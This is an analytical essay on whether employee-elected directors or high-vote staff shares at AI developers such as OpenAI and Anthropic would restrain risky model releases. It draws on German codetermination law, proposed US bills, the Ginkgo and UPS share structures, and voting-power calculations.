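# Staff representation on the boards of AI developers: would it restrain risk-taking?

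## What codetermination is and who controls the leading AI developers

Codetermination is a legal right of employees to share in governing the company they work for, through seats on its board, elected workplace councils, or both. Germany has perhaps the best-known version, which in its present form dates from the years after the Second World War. In American companies, shareholders normally elect the whole board, so employees can vote only if they own shares.

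Some writers and legislators want a form of codetermination at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The usual case for worker directors is that they make a firm fairer to its workers, or better run. For AI developers, the case rests mostly on external harm, which is harm that a company's decisions cause to people who are neither its owners nor its staff. If a developer releases a model that helps criminals break into hospital computers, the hospitals and their patients suffer most of the harm. Employees who build and test such models might use board seats to delay a release that executives and investors would rush. Judging how likely this is requires some knowledge of what boards do and who sits on them now.

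### Boards and the duties of directors

A company's board of directors appoints the chief executive, can dismiss them, and approves the largest decisions, while the executives run the business from day to day. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how the board of a typical American start-up hires and fires senior managers, approves budgets, pay and stock options, and guides long-term strategy, including a sale of the company. Seats on these boards tend to go to investors, who take a large risk when they buy into a young company and insist on seats to limit it.

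Every director owes the company a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully on its behalf. Staff directors, whom employees elect or nominate to the board, owe the same duty. A staff director usually has the same vote as the other directors and must use it for the company, not as the employees' delegate.

What counts as the company's good depends partly on its legal form. Directors of an ordinary American corporation work chiefly for the benefit of its shareholders. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must also weigh other interests. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before selling shares to the public, its directors must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a stated purpose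 of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. An Anthropic director who voted to delay a dangerous release could defend that vote as part of this duty, with or without a mandate from staff.

German companies have two boards. A management board of executives runs the company, and a supervisory board appoints those executives, monitors them, can dismiss them and has a say in major decisions. Nobody may belong to both, and worker directors sit on the supervisory board. An American company has a single board, and the chief executive is usually a member of it, as Sam Altman was when OpenAI's board dismissed him in November 2023. This complicates applying the German model to an American developer, because a staff director on a single board would debate and vote alongside the chief executive, who is also indirectly that director's boss.

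### The German rules

Workers' share of seats depends mainly on the size of the company. Firms with 500 to 2,000 employees must allot one third of the supervisory board to workers, and firms with more than 2,000 must allot one half (Jäger and Schoefer, *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, 2026). OpenAI had about 700 employees in November 2023, so a German company of the same size would have had to allot one third.

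Giving workers and shareholders equal numbers of board seats is called parity, but in most large German firms it doesn't give them equal power, because the shareholder side keeps a casting vote. On a supervisory board of twelve, for example, each side has six members. If a vote ties, the board votes again, and if the second vote also ties, the chair gets an extra vote. The shareholder side can insist on choosing the chair, so it wins seven to six if each side votes as a bloc.

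Full parity, without that advantage for shareholders, exists only in coal, iron and steel, where a neutral extra member can break a tie. According to *Codetermination and power in the workplace*, a paper from the Economic Policy Institute, an American research organisation, the leaders of German heavy industry had helped to finance the Nazis and had supplied the machinery of both world wars. To prevent a repetition, the Allies took several steps to move power away from the industrialists, including a 1948 statute that gave workers half the board seats at large firms in these industries. Worker seats there began partly as a restraint on an industry that the occupiers thought dangerous to everyone else, which is similar to the present argument about AI.

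German unions liked the result enough to drop their demand for nationalisation and campaign for parity across the economy. Employers resisted, and a 1952 law gave workers in other industries only a third of the seats at large firms, which the unions regarded as a defeat. In 1976 the Social Democrats raised the share to half at the largest firms, but gave shareholders the casting vote as a concession to their business-friendly coalition partner, the Free Democrats.

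Until 1994 the one-third rule also covered stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees. A reform that year exempted those founded after 10 August 1994 but kept the rule for older ones. Economists can therefore study what worker directors do by comparing companies covered by the rule with otherwise similar ones that were exempt.

### Works councils and collective bargaining

Board seats are one of several ways German employees have a say in their companies. Another is the works council, a body separate from the board that employees may elect at any workplace with at least five employees. Jäger and Schoefer estimate that about 40 percent of German workers have one. The council shares decisions over working hours, leave schedules, staff monitoring and dismissal procedures, but not over which products the company develops or when it releases them. A works council at an AI developer might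 still matter indirectly for safety, since its rights over dismissals could make it harder to fire an employee who had raised a safety concern.

In collective bargaining, unions and employers negotiate pay and conditions. In Germany they mostly negotiate for a whole industry at a time, and employers can choose whether to accept the result. Agreements covered about 52 percent of German workers in 2020, although only 15 percent belonged to a union. In the American private sector, where unions bargain employer by employer, coverage is roughly 6 percent.

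American law also limits what a union may bargain over. *Codetermination and power in the workplace* recounts how the Supreme Court restricted unions' bargaining rights in 1981, citing "an employer's need for unencumbered decision-making". A union at an American AI developer could therefore win a contract on pay and hours but would probably still have no right to bargain over whether a model is ready for release. This is a large part of why board seats appeal to people who are worried about the product rather than the workplace.

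### Board seats elsewhere in Europe

Many European countries give workers seats on company boards, but Germany gives them an unusually large number. worker-participation.eu, a reference site of the European Trade Union Institute, covers the members of the European Union, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, 30 states in all. Fourteen of them require by law that employees be represented on boards in both the private and the public sector. Five require it only in state-owned companies, and 11, including Britain, have no general requirement. The minimum company size for the requirement ranges from 25 employees in Sweden to 1,000 in France and Luxembourg. Employee representatives most commonly hold a third of the seats.

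Countries also differ on who may serve. In most, the representatives are employees of the company. In the Netherlands, the works council nominates them, but they may not work for the company or for a union that bargains with it. An AI developer that copied the Dutch rule would get directors with no job at the company to lose and presumably no staff shares to protect, but it would lose the inside knowledge that makes staff directors appealing.

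### Who elects the boards of the AI developers

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation it controls, and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. After the restructuring of October 2025, the Foundation's own board consisted of seven independent directors and Altman, the chief executive, and nearly all of them also sat on the Group's board. Two financial executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards in 2026, as Tarre reported in *OpenAI appoints fintech chiefs to governance boards* (2026). The Foundation also appointed Paul Christiano to its board, without an employee election. Christiano, who led research at OpenAI on aligning AI systems with human interests from 2017 to 2021, attends the Group's board meetings but cannot vote.

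OpenAI's employees own part of the company. At the restructuring, current and former employees, together with investors other than Microsoft and the Foundation, held 47 percent of the Group. Their shares give them a claim on the Group's value but no power to appoint directors. OpenAI filed confidential paperwork in June 2026 for a possible stock-market listing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). A listing would bring in new shareholders, but it would not change who appoints the board unless OpenAI also rewrote the Foundation's rights.

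The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects and removes a majority of the company's directors. Its appointees first became a majority in April 2026, when the Trust added Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, Anthropic announced. The seven co-founders control the other seats, according to the company's October 2026 filing. Through a company of their own, they hold a single special share with 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote, which elects the directors the Trust does not choose. Public investors share the remaining 49.9 percent, however many shares they buy. The founders' share disappears once the number of founders in their company has been below three for 90 days, Lichtenberg explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Anthropic's ordinary shares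 began trading on Nasdaq in November, Revell reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026).

The filing also creates Class E, a class of shares for employees other than the founders, which has no equivalent in the German system. These shares have no financial value and carry votes only on "certain limited matters". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, reads the filing as allowing the founders and the employees, acting together, to overrule the Trust. If this reading is right, Class E gives staff real influence in a dispute over who controls the company. It does not give them a director, because the Trust and the founders fill every board seat between them (Popular AI (2026), *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

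Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose board is elected by shareholders. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of the votes between them because they own shares that carry ten votes each, while an ordinary share carries one. DeepMind is based in London, but this doesn't give its staff a right to board seats because Britain has no general rule requiring worker directors.

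Meta's shareholders elect its directors as well. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* mentions that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, holds super-voting shares. These shares have long given him more than half of the votes.

No staff-elected director appears to sit on any of these four boards. Bodies other than the staff fill every seat at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the companies' own documents. The case is weaker for Alphabet and Meta, because the only evidence is that neither has announced a staff seat. But listed companies have to disclose how they choose their directors, so a staff seat would be hard to miss. Several chief executives and founders serve on these boards and are employees, but the staff did not elect them. Unless the law changes, employees could get seats only with the consent of whoever now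 holds control: a foundation at OpenAI, the trustees and founders at Anthropic, and a few founders with high-vote shares at Alphabet and Meta.

### Restraint or pressure

Supporters of staff directors argue that the people who train and test a model see its failures before the board does, and that directors otherwise depend on what executives choose to tell them. Research on codetermination offers some support for this. Carrying information between employees and the board is one of the better-documented roles of worker directors, and they give other directors a closer view of how the company operates. Supporters therefore expect staff directors at an AI developer to bring bad news to the board early and vote to wait.

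Staff directors might instead vote for faster development, because employees' pay and prospects depend on the company's success. Many AI staff also hold equity, such as shares or options, which gains when the company's value rises. *Codetermination and power in the workplace* reports that German worker directors often defer to the shareholders' side because they recognise that workers benefit when the company does well. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned, according to Fan and Nguyen.

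Both predictions can be true of the same person. A researcher may know exactly how a model fails and also own shares that a six-month delay would make less valuable. The dispute is over whether the researcher would vote based on that knowledge or on the value of the shares.

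## Ways to give AI staff board seats or votes

That researcher's vote matters only if it can affect the outcome. A law could reserve board seats for directors whom employees elect. A developer could also offer such seats voluntarily, or give its employees shares with extra votes. These designs differ in how much of the board the staff would choose and how easily someone else could take that power back.

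### Seats required by law

Three American senators have proposed that employees elect part of the board at large companies, though none of the proposals is specifically about AI. Tammy Baldwin's Reward Work Act of March 2018 would bar a company from listing its shares on a national exchange unless its employees elected some of the directors, with one vote per employee. Elizabeth Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act followed that August. Neither bill became law. Bernie Sanders has also put forward a plan, which would give employees a higher share of seats. *Lifting Labor's Voice* (Strine, Kovvali and Williams, 2022) explains that the senators wanted large companies to give more weight to workers' interests at a time when shareholders were taking a growing part of the profits.

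A more recent European proposal does discuss AI. Spain's labour ministry commissioned a group of academics, the International High-Level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work, to report on that subject. The committee summarised its ideas for a conference on AI in *Towards a Right to Shape AI*. Its rule on board seats would apply to every firm with at least 50 employees, but it considers the seats especially important at firms that develop or deploy AI, because staff should be able to "reorient the corporate purpose, and the nature of products and services delivered". This proposal is closer to the argument about dangerous models than the American bills are.

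| Proposal | Companies covered | Directors whom staff elect |
|---|---|---|
| Baldwin (2018) | Companies listed on a US exchange | At least one third |
| Warren (2018) | Receipts above $1 billion, listed or not | At least 40 percent |
| Sanders | Revenues or assets of at least $100 million | 45 percent |
| Spanish committee (2026) | 50 to 1,000 employees | One third |
| Spanish committee (2026) | More than 1,000 employees | One half |

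Warren's rule would cover OpenAI, whose revenue is far above $1 billion, whether or not it lists its shares. Baldwin's would cover Anthropic, whose shares have traded on Nasdaq since November 2026, but would not cover OpenAI until it lists too. Under all the American proposals, staff directors would be a minority. Warren's rule would give employees four seats on a board of ten, so they could not outvote the other six directors to block a release if those six agreed on it, though they may have other kinds of influence.

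The Spanish committee's upper tier is stronger. The committee cites Germany as its model, specifically the full parity of the German coal and steel industries rather than the weaker version in which shareholders keep a casting vote. A Spanish law would not reach the main American developers, though, because foreign countries do not try to regulate the boards of companies both incorporated and headquartered in the United States, as Dammann (2024) points out in *Codetermination's Moment of Truth*.

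An American law would also have to accommodate the unusual board structures that developers already have. Under a 40 percent rule, the OpenAI Foundation would keep control by appointing six of ten directors. Anthropic would be harder to accommodate, because its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. If the Trust chose six of ten directors and the staff chose four, the shareholders, including the founders, would elect nobody. Congress would have to accept that or take the majority away from the Trust. Shifting power from trustees who have no financial stake to staff who own shares could increase commercial pressure on the board.

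The American bills leave many details open. They direct the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock markets, to write fair election rules with the National Labor Relations Board, which oversees union elections. They also do not require a worker director to work for the company, so staff at a developer could elect an outside safety researcher who owns none of its shares.

Only lawmakers could repeal a board seat required by law, but companies could try to make it matter less. Delaware law lets a board delegate decisions to committees, so a hostile majority could move the decision about a model's release to a committee with no staff directors. Dammann argues that a law on worker directors would need further rules to prevent this, and would also need to stop shareholders from dismissing directors elected by staff. Companies also avoid such laws where they can. Tesla has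 a large factory in Germany, but according to Dammann it avoided the German rules on worker directors by incorporating under a European Union statute instead of the German one.

The Spanish committee also proposes letting works councils veto the introduction of AI systems that affect how people work. At an AI developer, this veto might matter more than the board seats. It is meant to protect employees from software that hires, monitors or evaluates them, but developers also use their own newest models internally, for instance to write code, often before the public can use them. A works council could perhaps stop a developer from using a new model internally, though it would have no say over the model's release.

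### Seats and committees by choice

AI developers can give staff more power without waiting for a law. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, Nathan Schneider, Divya Siddarth and Joal Stein recommend that AI companies experiment with this. They suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic could set up worker-run committees with a say over decisions that managers now make alone, and point to German worker directors as a model. They want the electorate to be as broad as possible, from elite engineers to support staff. They would also include outsiders, for example through a council of experts and members of the public that might hold its own board seat.

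The OpenAI Foundation could easily hold an election among the staff and appoint the winner to the board of OpenAI Group, but it could also dismiss that person at any time. Anthropic's Trust could likewise fill one of its seats with the staff's choice, then choose someone else at the next election. A staff director who depends on the appointing body's goodwill is in a weak position to oppose it, and might lose that goodwill by disagreeing over a risky release.

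Companies have abandoned commitments of this kind before. Schneider, Siddarth and Stein mention Etsy, an online marketplace that gave up its plan to become a public benefit corporation under pressure from investors, and Visa, which began as a cooperative of banks and later passed to investors. To make a commitment harder to reverse, they suggest placing the company under a permanent trust with employee seats on its board, or giving an outside body a "golden share" that lets it block specified violations of the company's mission. They acknowledge that investors may be reluctant to fund a company structured this way, and that it may be too late to adopt such a structure once powerful investors are in place.

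Law professors Brett McDonnell and Matthew Bodie propose, according to Dammann, that the government offer more flexible employment rules to companies that voluntarily give workers a role in governance. This reward is probably too small to matter to an AI developer, since a few months' lead over a competitor can be worth far more.

*Shared Code* also qualifies its own idea, warning that employees do not always have the information they need. The Collective Intelligence Project cautions against relying on them to act in the public interest, particularly when a small number of elite employees stand to make a great deal of money. A broad electorate helps somewhat by stopping the richest employees from outvoting everyone else, but not much if most of the other voters own shares too. The paper recommends "a culture of responsibility and care among workers", which is sensible, but a board cannot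 enforce it.

### Ten votes for each staff share

The most ambitious proposal would give staff control of the whole board. Griffin (2025), in *Who should control AI?*, argues that employees have held OpenAI to account better than its nonprofit has, and that nobody understands the ethics of a technology better than the people building it. She points to the employees who exposed wrongdoing at Meta, Theranos and Enron. But one employee can expose wrongdoing, while electing a board takes a majority, and most employees of those companies did not speak out. These cases are therefore a better argument for protecting whistleblowers than for letting staff choose the directors.

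Her model is Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company that engineers cells. She says it worried about the misuse of synthetic biology much as people now worry about AI. Founders of technology companies often keep control through shares that carry extra votes, as at Alphabet and Meta. Ginkgo extended such shares to its employees when it went public in 2021. Employees receive ordinary Class A shares, with one vote each, and once a year they may convert them into Class B shares, with ten votes each. If they sell the shares or leave the company, the shares go back to one vote each.

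Suppose that staff own a fraction *s* of all shares, and that each of their shares has ten votes. They have 10*s* votes against 1 − *s* for everyone else, so they hold a majority when

10*s* > 1 − *s*, that is, 11*s* > 1, or *s* > 1/11.

If staff shares have ten votes each and all other shares have one, staff who hold a fraction *s* of the shares have 10*s* / (1 + 9*s*) of the votes. Staff with one eleventh of the shares (about 9.1 percent) therefore have half the votes, and staff with 15 percent have about 64 percent.

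Staff can lose such a majority without anybody deciding to end it. Staff with 12 percent of the shares have about 58 percent of the votes. If they sell a quarter of those shares, perhaps in a tender offer (an organised purchase of employees' shares at a set price), they keep 9 percent of the shares and just under half of the votes. Issuing new shares to investors also reduces the staff's portion of the votes, and AI developers issue a lot of them to pay for computing power.

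The 9.1 percent figure also holds only if nobody except staff has ten-vote shares. If founders own a fraction *f* of the company in a separate class of ten-vote shares, staff outvote everyone else only when 11*s* > 1 + 9*f*. With founders at 10 percent, staff would need more than 17 percent. Employees of Alphabet, whose founders have ten-vote shares, would face this higher threshold. At Anthropic, the founders' special share guarantees them 50.1 percent of the general vote, so ten-vote shares could never give other employees a majority. At OpenAI, extra votes for shareholders would not affect the board, because the Foundation appoints it. Griffin's plan therefore depends on the people now in control giving up some of their power.

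If founders count as staff, as they do at Ginkgo, they can control the staff vote. In a company with 1,000 employees, two founders who own 60 percent of the staff shares could outvote the other 998. Under Baldwin's rule of one vote per employee, the same founders would have two votes in 1,000. High-vote shares give employees power in proportion to the company stock they own, so those with the most votes would also lose the most from a delay.

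### What happened at Ginkgo and UPS

Founders can dominate a staff share class, as they do at Ginkgo. According to Ginkgo Bioworks' *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders & Proxy Statement* (2026), there were about 53.2 million Class A shares and 9.0 million Class B shares in April 2026. Class B made up 14 percent of the voting shares but had 63 percent of the votes. Four founders, Jason Kelly, Reshma Shetty, Bartholomew Canton and Austin Che, held about 91 percent of Class B. Including their Class A shares, they had 58 percent of all votes. The other Class B holders had about 6 percent between them.

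Class B also has the right to elect a quarter of the directors on its own. These seats look most like staff seats, but they belong to the company's two most senior managers. Class B's two candidates in 2026 were Kelly, the chief executive, and Shetty, the president.

Griffin accepts that the founders hold most of the employee shares, but expects power to pass to other employees as the founders retire and their shares return to one vote. On the 2026 figures, the founders' retirement alone would not be enough. If all four left, the remaining Class B shares would carry only about 12 percent of the votes. They would also make up about 1.3 percent of all shares, below the 2 percent Class B needs to keep its right to elect a quarter of the board. To hold a majority of the votes, the other employees would need nearly seven times as many Class B shares as they and any other remaining holders have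 now. They may reach that number, since they receive more shares over time and can convert them, but *Shared Code* looks optimistic in expecting that Ginkgo's employees will probably gain control of the board.

Ginkgo has struggled since going public, but this is weak evidence about staff control because the founders have had the votes. The company lost about $2.1 billion in 2022 and $313 million in 2025, according to accounts on edgar.tools. In August 2024 it merged every forty shares into one, which companies usually do when their share price is very low. In early 2026 it announced that it would move its biosecurity business into a separate private company with new investors and concentrate on automated laboratories. Daniel Marshall, who manages ownership and communications at Ginkgo, told Griffin that employees have vigorously debated the possible effects of particular programmes. Griffin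 does not report a case in which employees' votes stopped one.

UPS, the American delivery company, has a much longer record. Current and former employees owned about 90 percent of its stock when it went public in 1999, and they kept ten votes per share while public investors got one. Griffin writes that employees now own about 15 percent of the shares and control 64 percent of the votes, which fits the formula above. But the ten-vote shares belong mainly to a wider group of employees, retirees, and the trusts and descendants of the founders, according to UPS's annual report. A retiree living on dividends may want something different from a driver or a pilot, and Ginkgo's rule about leavers exists to prevent votes from drifting away from current staff in this way.

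Outside investors have tried for years to abolish the extra votes at UPS. Support for one vote per share rose from 21 percent in 2013 to 38 percent in 2025, according to a shareholder's statement published by PRI, a network of institutional investors. In May 2026 the shareholder John Chevedden proposed it again, and the board opposed him. UPS reported about 418 million votes in favour and 615 million against, or roughly 40 percent support. The ten-vote shares carry all ten votes in these ballots, so their holders have a large say in whether they keep their power. That makes the design hard to remove once a company has adopted it. The UPS case does not show whether such power would restrain a dangerous technology, because delivering parcels involves no comparable risk to outsiders.

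### What American law allows

An American company that wants its employees to vote for directors normally has to make them shareholders of some kind. Delaware, where OpenAI Group and Anthropic are incorporated, gives companies a lot of freedom in this. Each share has one vote unless the company's charter, its founding document, sets a different rule. The ten-vote staff shares and reserved seats at Ginkgo Bioworks, also a Delaware corporation, are an example of what a charter can do.

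A charter could probably also give each employee one vote. The company would issue every employee a single share with no financial value and the right to vote for certain directors, and would take the share back when the employee left. Anthropic's Class E shares are similar but do not elect directors. Adding that right would require the board to propose a charter change and the existing shareholders to approve it, but would not require an act of Congress.

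Reversing the change later would also take an amendment. Delaware law generally gives a class of shares its own vote on an amendment that would harm its special rights, so staff could block the reversal. Companies can also set higher voting thresholds. Quartr's *Ginkgo Bioworks (DNA) Proxy Filing summary* records that Ginkgo needed two-thirds approval for charter changes in 2024, and that those changes left Class B's right to elect directors intact. A staff right in a charter is therefore weaker than one in a statute but much stronger than an appointment that a foundation or trust can withdraw.

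Worker committees face a different legal problem. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 forbids employers to dominate or finance a "labor organization". The term covers almost any body of employees that deals with the employer over matters such as pay, hours or working conditions. Congress wanted to stop companies from keeping out independent unions by creating unions they controlled. In 1992 the National Labor Relations Board ordered Electromation, a manufacturer in Indiana, to dissolve committees it had set up to discuss subjects such as absenteeism and pay.

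A committee that considered only whether a model was safe to release would probably be lawful, because a release is not a working condition. Its legality would be less certain if it also discussed workloads on the safety team or the dismissal of someone who had raised a concern, as it might well want to. Strine and colleagues would like boards to have workforce committees with the authority to set up European-style works councils, as part of a wider reform of labour law. In their view, board seats work in Europe because works councils and unions support the worker directors, and a seat without that support would achieve less.

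### Who would count as staff

Each of these designs also needs a rule for who can vote, and the first difficulty is whether to include managers. The National Labor Relations Act excludes supervisors from its protections, and Strine and colleagues warn that many American workers have a manager's title but little of the power. If a law on worker directors borrowed this exclusion, it might shut out an AI developer's research team leaders, who are among those who know most about a model's faults. If it let every manager vote, executives would help elect the directors who are supposed to check them, although with one vote per person they would be too few to matter much.

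Contractors raise the opposite problem, because a company that disliked its electorate could shrink it by moving work to outside firms. Strine and colleagues want lawmakers to prevent this. AI developers already depend on many people they do not employ, such as those who label data or rate a model's answers, often in poorer countries and through intermediaries. The International High-Level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work would require companies to identify these workers and work towards including them in representation. It suggests that even people whose data train the models might count. It concedes that the definition would be very hard to apply, and that part-time outsourced workers would need some form of proportional weight.

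Who should vote depends on what the votes are for. If the aim is to bring knowledge of dangerous models to the board, researchers and testers matter most, but a moderator in Nairobi who has seen what a model produces may also know more than a salesman in San Francisco. If the aim is to offset financial interests, data workers are well suited because they seldom own shares. However, the company may find it easier to pressure workers on short contracts.

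Overseas employees are the most disputed group. Strine and colleagues lean towards limiting the vote to workers in the United States. They argue that workers spread across many countries have more divergent interests than workers in one, that elections across borders would be costly to supervise, and that the senators' purpose was to help American workers. They also worry that a brutal government could pressure workers in its territory to vote as it wished. They admit that the limit would be morally awkward, because American workers are usually better paid than their foreign colleagues.

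Dammann replies that foreign shareholders may already vote in American companies, so it would be inconsistent to refuse foreign workers. If workplace democracy protects people's dignity, he argues, it should protect them everywhere. He adds that a vote limited to Americans would give companies a reason to move jobs abroad, where the workforce would have no say. And because boards usually know less about their foreign operations than their domestic ones, a director elected partly by overseas staff could be especially useful. But he agrees that including foreign workers would make boards more divided and elections slower, and he concludes that the answer depends on how one weighs benefits and drawbacks that cannot be measured on the same scale.

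The national security objection is the most serious one for AI, which Dammann names as an example of a strategically important industry. A foreign government might press a developer's employees in its country to elect a candidate who secretly worked for its intelligence service, giving that person access to the developer's plans. Dammann proposes treating foreign workers as American law treats foreign investors, whose purchases the government reviews and can block. The government could exempt sensitive companies, limit the number of directors from abroad, or exclude workers in particular countries. But exempting sensitive companies could leave out the frontier developers for which people now want staff directors.

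Germany excludes workers based abroad from voting for board representatives, Denmark and France let them vote if the company employs them directly, and the Netherlands leaves the choice to the company. No European country requires votes for the employees of foreign subsidiaries. An American law could follow one of these models, cap the overseas vote, or let overseas staff choose a single director. The choice would matter a great deal at Google DeepMind, because many of its researchers work in London. If a British subsidiary employs them, they would get no vote for Alphabet's board under either a rule limited to staff in the United States or one like Denmark's.

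## What a minority of staff directors can do

Suppose the staff of an American developer elected two of its seven directors. The company's testers find that a new model can help a novice break into hospital computers, and they want three more months to fix it. The chief executive wants to release it next week. The staff directors can tell the rest of the board what the testers found, vote against the release, or try to make going ahead slower and more difficult. How much they can achieve depends on who the other five directors are and whether the decision comes to the board.

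### Bringing the testers' findings to the board

Directors normally learn about a product from the executives who want to sell it. A staff director can go to the testers directly, then question the chief executive's account in front of the other directors. Delaware law also lets any director inspect the company's records for a purpose related to the role, so a staff director could ask for the full test results instead of a summary.

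Economists make a similar argument about companies in general, and add that staff accept a board's decisions more readily when they hear the reasons (Balsmeier, Bermig and colleagues, *Corporate Governance and Employee Power in the Boardroom*, 2011). Interviews with European worker directors suggest that the information does reach other directors and managers. *Codetermination and power in the workplace* quotes a French worker director as saying that shareholders' representatives were often surprised by things that workers thought basic. A Finnish one said that managers sought out conversations because they felt cut off from the employees. In a Swedish survey, 61 percent of directors thought that worker directors were good for the company and 9 percent thought they were bad.

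Staff also gain information through their directors. An Austrian worker director who was also the union's chief wage negotiator called the board's financial information a great help in pay talks.

But worker directors seem to influence only a narrow range of subjects. More than 90 percent of the Swedish directors said that worker representatives had a large effect on working conditions, yet the same representatives were almost inactive when the board discussed strategy. Fewer than 5 percent of Finnish worker representatives reported any influence over strategy, production, outsourcing or investment. Releasing a model is much closer to strategy than to working conditions. AI researchers might be less reticent, since their expertise is more relevant to a release than a machinist's is to a merger. Nobody can check this yet, because no frontier developer appears to have had a staff director.

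Staff directors might know things that the board could not find out otherwise. The outside directors at AI developers include bankers and the head of a drug company. They may be good judges of risk in general, but probably few of them could read a set of test results and notice which tests were missing, as a researcher who runs such tests could.

However, executives can bring the head of testing to a board meeting, and the board can hire outside evaluators or recruit an expert, as the OpenAI Foundation did when it appointed Paul Christiano. The works councils that Strine and colleagues favour could also inform the board without a staff director. Election by the staff does not guarantee inside knowledge either. Balsmeier and colleagues point out that the union officials on German boards come from outside the company, so it is hard to see how they could know its operations first-hand.

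This reply is convincing on general expertise, which a board can hire, but less so on bad news about a particular model, because executives usually choose who presents to the board and what the presentation covers. A head of testing may never be invited, and takes a risk by contradicting the chief executive in front of the board. A staff director attends without needing an invitation. One or two people elected from a company of several thousand will not have worked on most of its models, so they would still need colleagues to bring them problems, but they would give those colleagues a way to reach the board without going through management.

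### Secrecy and loyalty

Staff directors must keep the board's secrets like any other director, so they can bring information from staff to the board more easily than they can report back. They can ask the testers what went wrong, but if the board then overrules the testers, the staff directors may be unable to tell them why. Strine and colleagues compare them to directors from private equity or hedge funds, who also have someone outside the boardroom they want to talk to. Companies would need clear rules on what staff directors may discuss with the workforce.

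Sadowski (2021), in *Board-Level Codetermination in Germany*, notes that secrecy can put worker directors in a difficult position with the people who elected them. Secrecy also makes it easier for directors to compromise. Sadowski cites the sociologist Jansen, who thinks the role is a double bind because worker directors are supposed to oppose management and help it at the same time. Another sociologist, Höpner, found that German worker representation influences economic policy well beyond what the law requires, which is hard to reconcile with Jansen's view that it must fail.

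The duty of loyalty limits how staff directors may justify a vote. German lawyers understand the company's interest as long-term earning power and competitiveness, but they give directors wide discretion, which a director exceeds only through gross negligence or plainly irresponsible risks. Strine and colleagues write that worker directors in an ordinary Delaware corporation would have to be able to reconcile what they do for workers with stockholders' welfare.

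A vote to hold back the hospital-hacking model would be easy to defend on those terms, since lawsuits and a scandal would hurt stockholders too. It would be harder to defend if the harm fell entirely on outsiders and nobody could trace it to the company, which is when outsiders most need someone to object. The broader duties of a public benefit corporation would allow the vote even then, so the law would rarely stop a staff director at OpenAI or Anthropic from voting for caution, though it would not require them to.

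### When two votes out of seven count

Two seats out of seven can carry a third of the voting power or none of it, depending on how the other five directors vote. Game theorists measure this with a power index. The Banzhaf index starts by dividing the directors into blocs that always vote together. For any one bloc, it then goes through every possible combination of the other blocs and counts the cases in which adding this bloc turns a losing side into a winning one. With *n* blocs there are 2^(*n*−1) combinations of the others. If bloc *k* is decisive in *c* of them, its power is

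*B* = *c* / 2^(*n*−1).

Dividing each bloc's figure by the total for all blocs gives shares that add up to one.

Suppose a board has three investors, two mission trustees and two staff directors, and decisions need four votes. Mission trustees are directors whose job is to protect the company's public purpose, like those Anthropic's Trust elects. The staff lose with only their own two votes, but win if either the investors (five votes) or the trustees (four) join them. If the investors and trustees both agree with the staff, they already have five votes without them. The staff are therefore decisive in two of the four cases. The same is true of each of the other blocs, because any two blocs can win, so all three have equal power even though the investors have an extra seat.

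If one trustee's seat goes to a fourth investor, the investors can pass anything alone. The staff keep their two seats but have no voting power.

| Seven directors, four votes needed | Investors' share of power | Trustees' share | Staff's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 investors, 2 trustees, 2 staff | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 4 investors, 1 trustee, 2 staff | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 investors, 2 trustees who vote separately, 2 staff | 1/2 | 1/6 each | 1/6 |

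If the trustees do not act together, as in the last row, the staff need both of them to stop the investors, and the staff's share of power falls by half.

A high score on the index does not mean that staff will use their power for caution. On a board of three investors and two trustees, the investors can win every vote. Adding two staff directors would give the trustees enough potential allies to outvote them. But if the board has three trustees and two investors, adding two staff directors takes away the trustees' majority. The staff could then join the investors and release a model that the trustees wanted to hold back. Staff seats could therefore weaken restraint at a company such as Anthropic, where a mission-minded body controls the board.

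The same method can be applied to larger boards. If staff hold four of ten seats, as under Warren's bill, they have no voting power when the other six directors vote together, but about 61 percent of the voting power when those six vote independently. Their influence also depends on whether releases need the board's approval. If they do, a release needs six votes, so the four staff directors can block it with one ally. If the chief executive can release models without approval, the staff directors need two allies to order a halt.

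### Half the seats and a casting vote

Staff can hold half the seats and still have no voting power. On a twelve-member German board, the chair's casting vote lets the shareholder side win every dispute when it stays united. Under the *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (1976), the staff side can choose the vice-chair, but the vice-chair never has a casting vote.

Staff directors gain power when the shareholder directors divide. If the six shareholder directors split into a bloc of four that includes the chair and a bloc of two, the staff form a third bloc, and any two blocs together can win a vote. The staff then have a third of the power with half the seats. If all six shareholder directors vote independently, the staff's share of the power rises to about 84 percent, because the staff need only one of the six to win.

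Balsmeier and colleagues applied this reasoning to 189 listed German companies outside finance. They had no records of how directors voted, so they inferred the blocs from share ownership. They counted each shareholder with at least 5 percent as a bloc, assigned it seats roughly in proportion to its holding, and assigned the chair to the largest. They treated the directors who represented small shareholders as independent of one another. Their data cover 1998 to 2007 and contain 1,179 observations, each for one company in one year.

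Staff had no voting power in 41 percent of the observations. About two fifths of those observations, or roughly one in six overall, had staff directors who could never change the result of a vote. The median staff share of voting power was 33 percent, and companies' market value was highest when that share was about 43 percent.

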